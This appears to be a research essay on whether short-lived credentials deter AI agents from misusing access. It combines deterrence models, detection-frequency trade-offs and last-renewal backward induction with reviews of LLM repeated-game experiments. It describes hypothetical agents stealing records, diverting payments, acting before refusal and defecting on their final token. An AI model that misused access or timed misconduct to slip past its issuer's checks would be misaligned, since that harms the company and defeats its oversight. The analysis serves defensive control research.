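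The overnight agent copies records between two systems from 20:00 to 06:00. If one renewal in 5,000 fails and a lost night costs $2,000, the expected cost per renewal, c, is $0.40. With a three-hour lifetime, the agent can keep working for at least 90 minutes during an outage, but that would not have been enough for the failure at Microsoft in February 2026.

The company could instead have the agent save its progress regularly, so it can resume after an interruption. If a failed renewal then costs $50 instead of $2,000, c falls to $0.01 and a 30-minute lifetime becomes reasonable. The issuer should also refuse any renewal after 06:00, when the job ends.

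## Does a short lifetime leave an agent's incentives unchanged?

The damage-limitation argument treats an agent's motives as fixed, so an agent that would misuse a 90-day key would also misuse a one-hour token. This is a cautious planning assumption, but it isn't always true. An agent can take less with a 15-minute token than with a one-hour token before the issuer next checks on it. If it values its access, it may decide that the smaller gain is not worth the risk of losing that access. Shorter lifetimes can also make misuse more attractive, for example by leaving the issuer with less evidence at each check.

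### When the gain depends on the lifetime

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to misuse its access for one credential lifetime. It gains g(T) and keeps that gain whatever happens next. When it tries to renew, the issuer detects the misuse with probability p and refuses it any further credentials, which costs the agent future access worth V. The average cost of misuse is pV, so the prospect of losing access deters the agent if

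pV > g(T)

This is a special case of the deterrence condition from Clymer and colleagues, with lost access as the only penalty. The table shows three cases with p = 0.5.

| What the agent can gain | V | Lifetime | Gain g(T) | Average loss pV | Does it defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 8 | 1 hour | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 an hour | 8 | 15 minutes | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| 10, all at once | 8 | 1 hour | 10 | 4 | Yes |
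| 10, all at once | 8 | 15 minutes | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 an hour | 0 | 1 hour | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 an hour | 0 | 15 minutes | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |

In the first case, the shorter lifetime deters the agent without better detection or a harsher penalty. Any lifetime below 24 minutes would deter it, because 24 minutes of misuse is worth 4. This case might describe an agent that could sell customer records one at a time.

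The lifetime makes no difference to an agent that can take everything in one action, for example by diverting a single large payment.

An agent with nothing to lose defects at either lifetime, but before the first check it gains 2.5 with 15-minute tokens and 10 with one-hour tokens. It has no reason to stop, so it continues until the issuer cuts it off, which takes two lifetimes on average when p is 0.5. Its total gain is then 5 with 15-minute tokens and 20 with one-hour tokens. The shorter lifetime only limits the damage, because the agent makes the same choice and gains less from it.

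V may often be close to zero. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list ways for a platform to exclude an agent that breaks its rules, from limiting it to low-value dealings to banning it permanently. They warn that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. A developer whose model is banned might return with a slightly altered version and a clean record. An issuer inside one company has more control, because it decides which new agents to register, but V can still be low if other copies of the agent share its goal.

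Idowu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude, then nearly stopped colluding when the penalty was large enough. The penalty lowered the number each algorithm was learning to maximise. Refusing to renew a credential has no such effect on a language model that has finished training.

### More checks and more break-ins

Shorter lifetimes give the issuer more chances to refuse renewal. An agent with a one-hour token can misuse its access for the full hour before its first check. With 15-minute tokens, it must pass checks at 15, 30 and 45 minutes to keep access that long. If each check has a 50% chance of catching it, it lasts the full hour one time in eight. If a full hour of misuse is worth 10 to the agent, its average gain falls to 4.7. Counting the check at the end of the hour, its chance of having lost access rises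 from 50% to 94%.

An outsider who has to steal each new credential takes a risk every time. Topalovic and colleagues make this argument about attackers who break into a certificate authority, and it depends on two safeguards. The authority's signing hardware will not issue certificates that last more than a few days. Browsers also keep a record of which websites use short-lived certificates and reject any longer-lived ones for those sites. An attacker who breaks in once therefore gets certificates that soon expire, and has to break in again to get more.

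With four-day certificates, an attacker would need 92 break-ins to keep access for a year. If the authority had an independent 1% chance of noticing each one, it would have a 60% chance of noticing at least one, compared with 1% for a single break-in. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an attacker might leave a hidden way back in after the first success. Some authorities may also sign a batch of certificates in advance, and an attacker could then steal several weeks' worth at once.

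An intruder who finds the invoice agent's token in a log has to read the log again every hour, which gives the company more chances to notice. The intruder is usually a person, so the added risk may also deter them. This does not apply to a hijacked agent, which can renew its token without breaking into anything.

### Less evidence at each check

The examples so far kept p at 0.5 for every lifetime, but an issuer that checks more often has less new behaviour to examine each time. If p falls in proportion to the lifetime, it is 0.125 with a 15-minute token. The agent's average loss then falls from 4 to 1 and no longer outweighs its gain of 2.5. The shorter lifetime therefore has no deterrent effect, because the risk has shrunk along with the gain. A 15-minute lifetime would deter the agent only if p stayed above 0.31.

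Detection can fall even faster if the evidence is noisy. Suppose an honest invoice agent averages 100 unusual queries an hour and a defecting one averages 130, with random variation around both averages. An issuer that checks once an hour and refuses to renew at 130 or more catches about half the defectors and wrongly refuses an honest agent about 0.2% of the time.

Over five minutes, the averages are only 8.3 and 10.8. If the issuer refuses agents at 11 or more, it still catches about half of the defectors at each check, but it also refuses 22% of honest agents. At that rate, 95% of honest agents would lose access within an hour, and an agent that expects to lose access anyway has little reason to behave. The issuer could make false alarms as rare as before by refusing only at 21 or more, but it would then catch only about 5% of defectors per hour.

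A well-known result in game theory shows that this problem can undermine cooperation more generally. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who work together repeatedly and have only imperfect evidence of each other's conduct. They compared three changes:

- a lower interest rate, which makes future income count for more
- a shorter period before the partners can change what they are doing
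- a shorter delay before the partners learn what the evidence shows

If the partners can observe each other perfectly, all three changes are equivalent. If the evidence is imperfect, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce them when the interest rate is already small. In an earlier version of the paper, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1988) wrote that shorter periods can even "destroy all incentives for cooperation".

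Shortening a credential's lifetime most resembles the third change, since the issuer acts on its evidence sooner. The comparison is not exact, because each partner in the model has to be willing to carry out the punishment, whereas a company can commit its issuer to a fixed rule. The result is still a good reason not to judge an agent on five minutes of ambiguous behaviour. The issuer can renew the credential every five minutes but decide only once an hour whether the behaviour is suspicious, using all the evidence so far. It would still refuse renewal immediately if the evidence were clear.

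Some kinds of evidence work well even with frequent checks. According to *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021), the 1991 paper also showed that partners who act frequently can still cooperate if they receive "bad news" signals, which are separate events that point to misconduct. For example, the company's database could include a decoy supplier that no honest agent has any reason to look up. Checking for that lookup every five minutes would cause no more false alarms than checking every hour.

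### Deadlines and the last renewal

An agent that might not get another credential has a reason to act early. Suppose it could take 10 units of money now, or 15 if it waits an hour for a larger batch of payments. It waits if it is sure to keep its access, but takes the 10 now if it has to renew within the hour and thinks the probability of refusal is above one third. The company loses less money in this example, but has one hour less in which it might notice the agent preparing. The effect depends on a real risk of refusal, because an agent whose credential is always renewed can keep waiting.

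The deterrent disappears when an agent knows it will not need to renew again. The invoice agent gets its last token at 13:10 and finishes its work at 13:50. V is then zero, since the agent would lose nothing from a later refusal. At 10 an hour, it could gain 10 from a one-hour last token, or 2.5 from a 15-minute one.

An agent that plans to misuse its last token may also misuse earlier ones. Suppose it values its access only because it plans to gain 2.5 by misusing its last 15-minute token. If it misuses the token before that, it gains 2.5 immediately and has a 0.5 chance of losing the later opportunity, an average loss of 1.25. The gain is larger, so it misuses that token too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier token. This reasoning fails if the agent also values its legitimate work enough, or if it does not know which renewal will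 be its last.

### Do language models respond to the chance of an ending?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models cooperate more when they have more to lose in the future. Many used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In some versions, the game has a fixed chance of ending after every round. A high chance of ending makes future rounds worth less, much as a low V makes future access worth less.

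Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered small models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments with ten fixed strategies. They told the models the chance of a match ending and asked them to maximise their score. Each player earned 3 points when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

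A player who defects against an opponent that never forgives gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 in every later round. The table compares that later loss with how often two of the models cooperated. The loss is calculated without the cap of 30 rounds per match.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gain from defecting now | Average later loss | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
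|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2 | 0.67 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices fit the deterrence condition well. It usually cooperated when the later loss was larger than the gain, and almost never did when the loss was smaller. GPT-4o mini cooperated most often when the later loss was smallest.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies became more common. That could explain small differences between the tournaments, but probably not Gemini's fall from 77% to 2%. Most matches in the last tournament ended after one round, before an opponent could have provoked Gemini.

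In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared six models with people from an earlier experiment. In some games, they told the models the chance of another round. In others, they announced a fixed number of rounds, chosen to give the same average length.

| What the players knew | People cooperated | Models cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
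| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |
| The game lasts 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| The game lasts 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| The game lasts 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |

People cooperated about four times as often when the chance of another round rose from 0% to 75%, while the models' cooperation rate barely changed. The models seem to have responded more to the wording. They cooperated twice as often when the game was described as having no chance of another round as when it was described as lasting one round, although the two games are the same.

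The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time when Zheng and colleagues told it the chance of another round, and 25% to 38% of the time when they told it the number of rounds. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 rarely cooperated in either case.

Other results are just as mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied how much future rewards counted in a game where players could give something up to help one another. Most models cooperated more when future rewards counted for more, and the effect was strongest in models trained to reason at length. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that telling players about each other's past conduct did more to promote cooperation when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), earlier studies found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly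 responded to the chance of another round.

### What models do in an announced last round

An agent that knows which renewal will be its last is more like a player in a game with an announced end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in cooperation games that usually lasted ten rounds, and told the models the length in advance.

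Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at first and 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time throughout.

These figures are imprecise for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, because Affonso tested each only once per combination of game and opponent, and only against fixed strategies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating entirely in the last round, so the pattern is probably not chance. If an agent treated its credentials as Gemini 3 Pro treated these games, its good behavior over nine renewals would be little guide to what it would do after the last one.

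A company might avoid this by not telling the agent which renewal is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know when a game would end cooperated in about nine out of ten valid moves through round 15. This only weakly supports hiding the end, because the players could also send each other messages. An agent could often guess which renewal is the last, for example from the number of invoices it has left.

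In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested both kinds of ending with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing benefited the group but left the contributor worse off.

The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game might continue than when it had a fixed length. However, it kept contributing as usual in an announced last round in all but one of the settings tested. The smaller models did not respond to either kind of ending.

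Teo concludes that the largest model recognised the type of game but did not reason backwards from its end, and suggests that more capable models may. Affonso's results for Gemini fit that explanation. But Claude Opus 4.6, which is also far more capable than Qwen 2.5, usually cooperated to the end, so training probably matters as well as capability.

### From games to agents at work

None of these experiments gave a model a credential or varied how long one lasted. They mostly varied how much future a player had to lose, which corresponds to V. They did not test whether a smaller gain g(T) tempts a model less, or whether a model notices a change in the chance of detection. The chance that a game would end also did not depend on how a player behaved, whereas an issuer that detects misuse refuses renewal because of it.

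The researchers usually told the models the rules and how the game might end. A deployed agent may not know how long its token lasts, because the software around the language model should handle its credentials. If the model doesn't know the lifetime, shortening it cannot change the model's choices, and the assumption of unchanged incentives is correct. The agent might still learn the lifetime from a settings file or a failed request.

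Results for one model may not apply to its successor either. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A company that found its agent responded well to short lifetimes would have to test it again after every model change.

A more direct test would place agents in a simulated company with something worth taking. Researchers could give some agents one-hour tokens and others 15-minute tokens, tell only half of each group how long the tokens last, and refuse to renew the token of any agent caught misusing its access. If short lifetimes deter misuse, the informed agents with 15-minute tokens should start misusing their access less often than the informed agents with one-hour tokens. If short lifetimes only limit damage, both groups should start equally often, but the agents with 15-minute tokens should take less before losing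 access.
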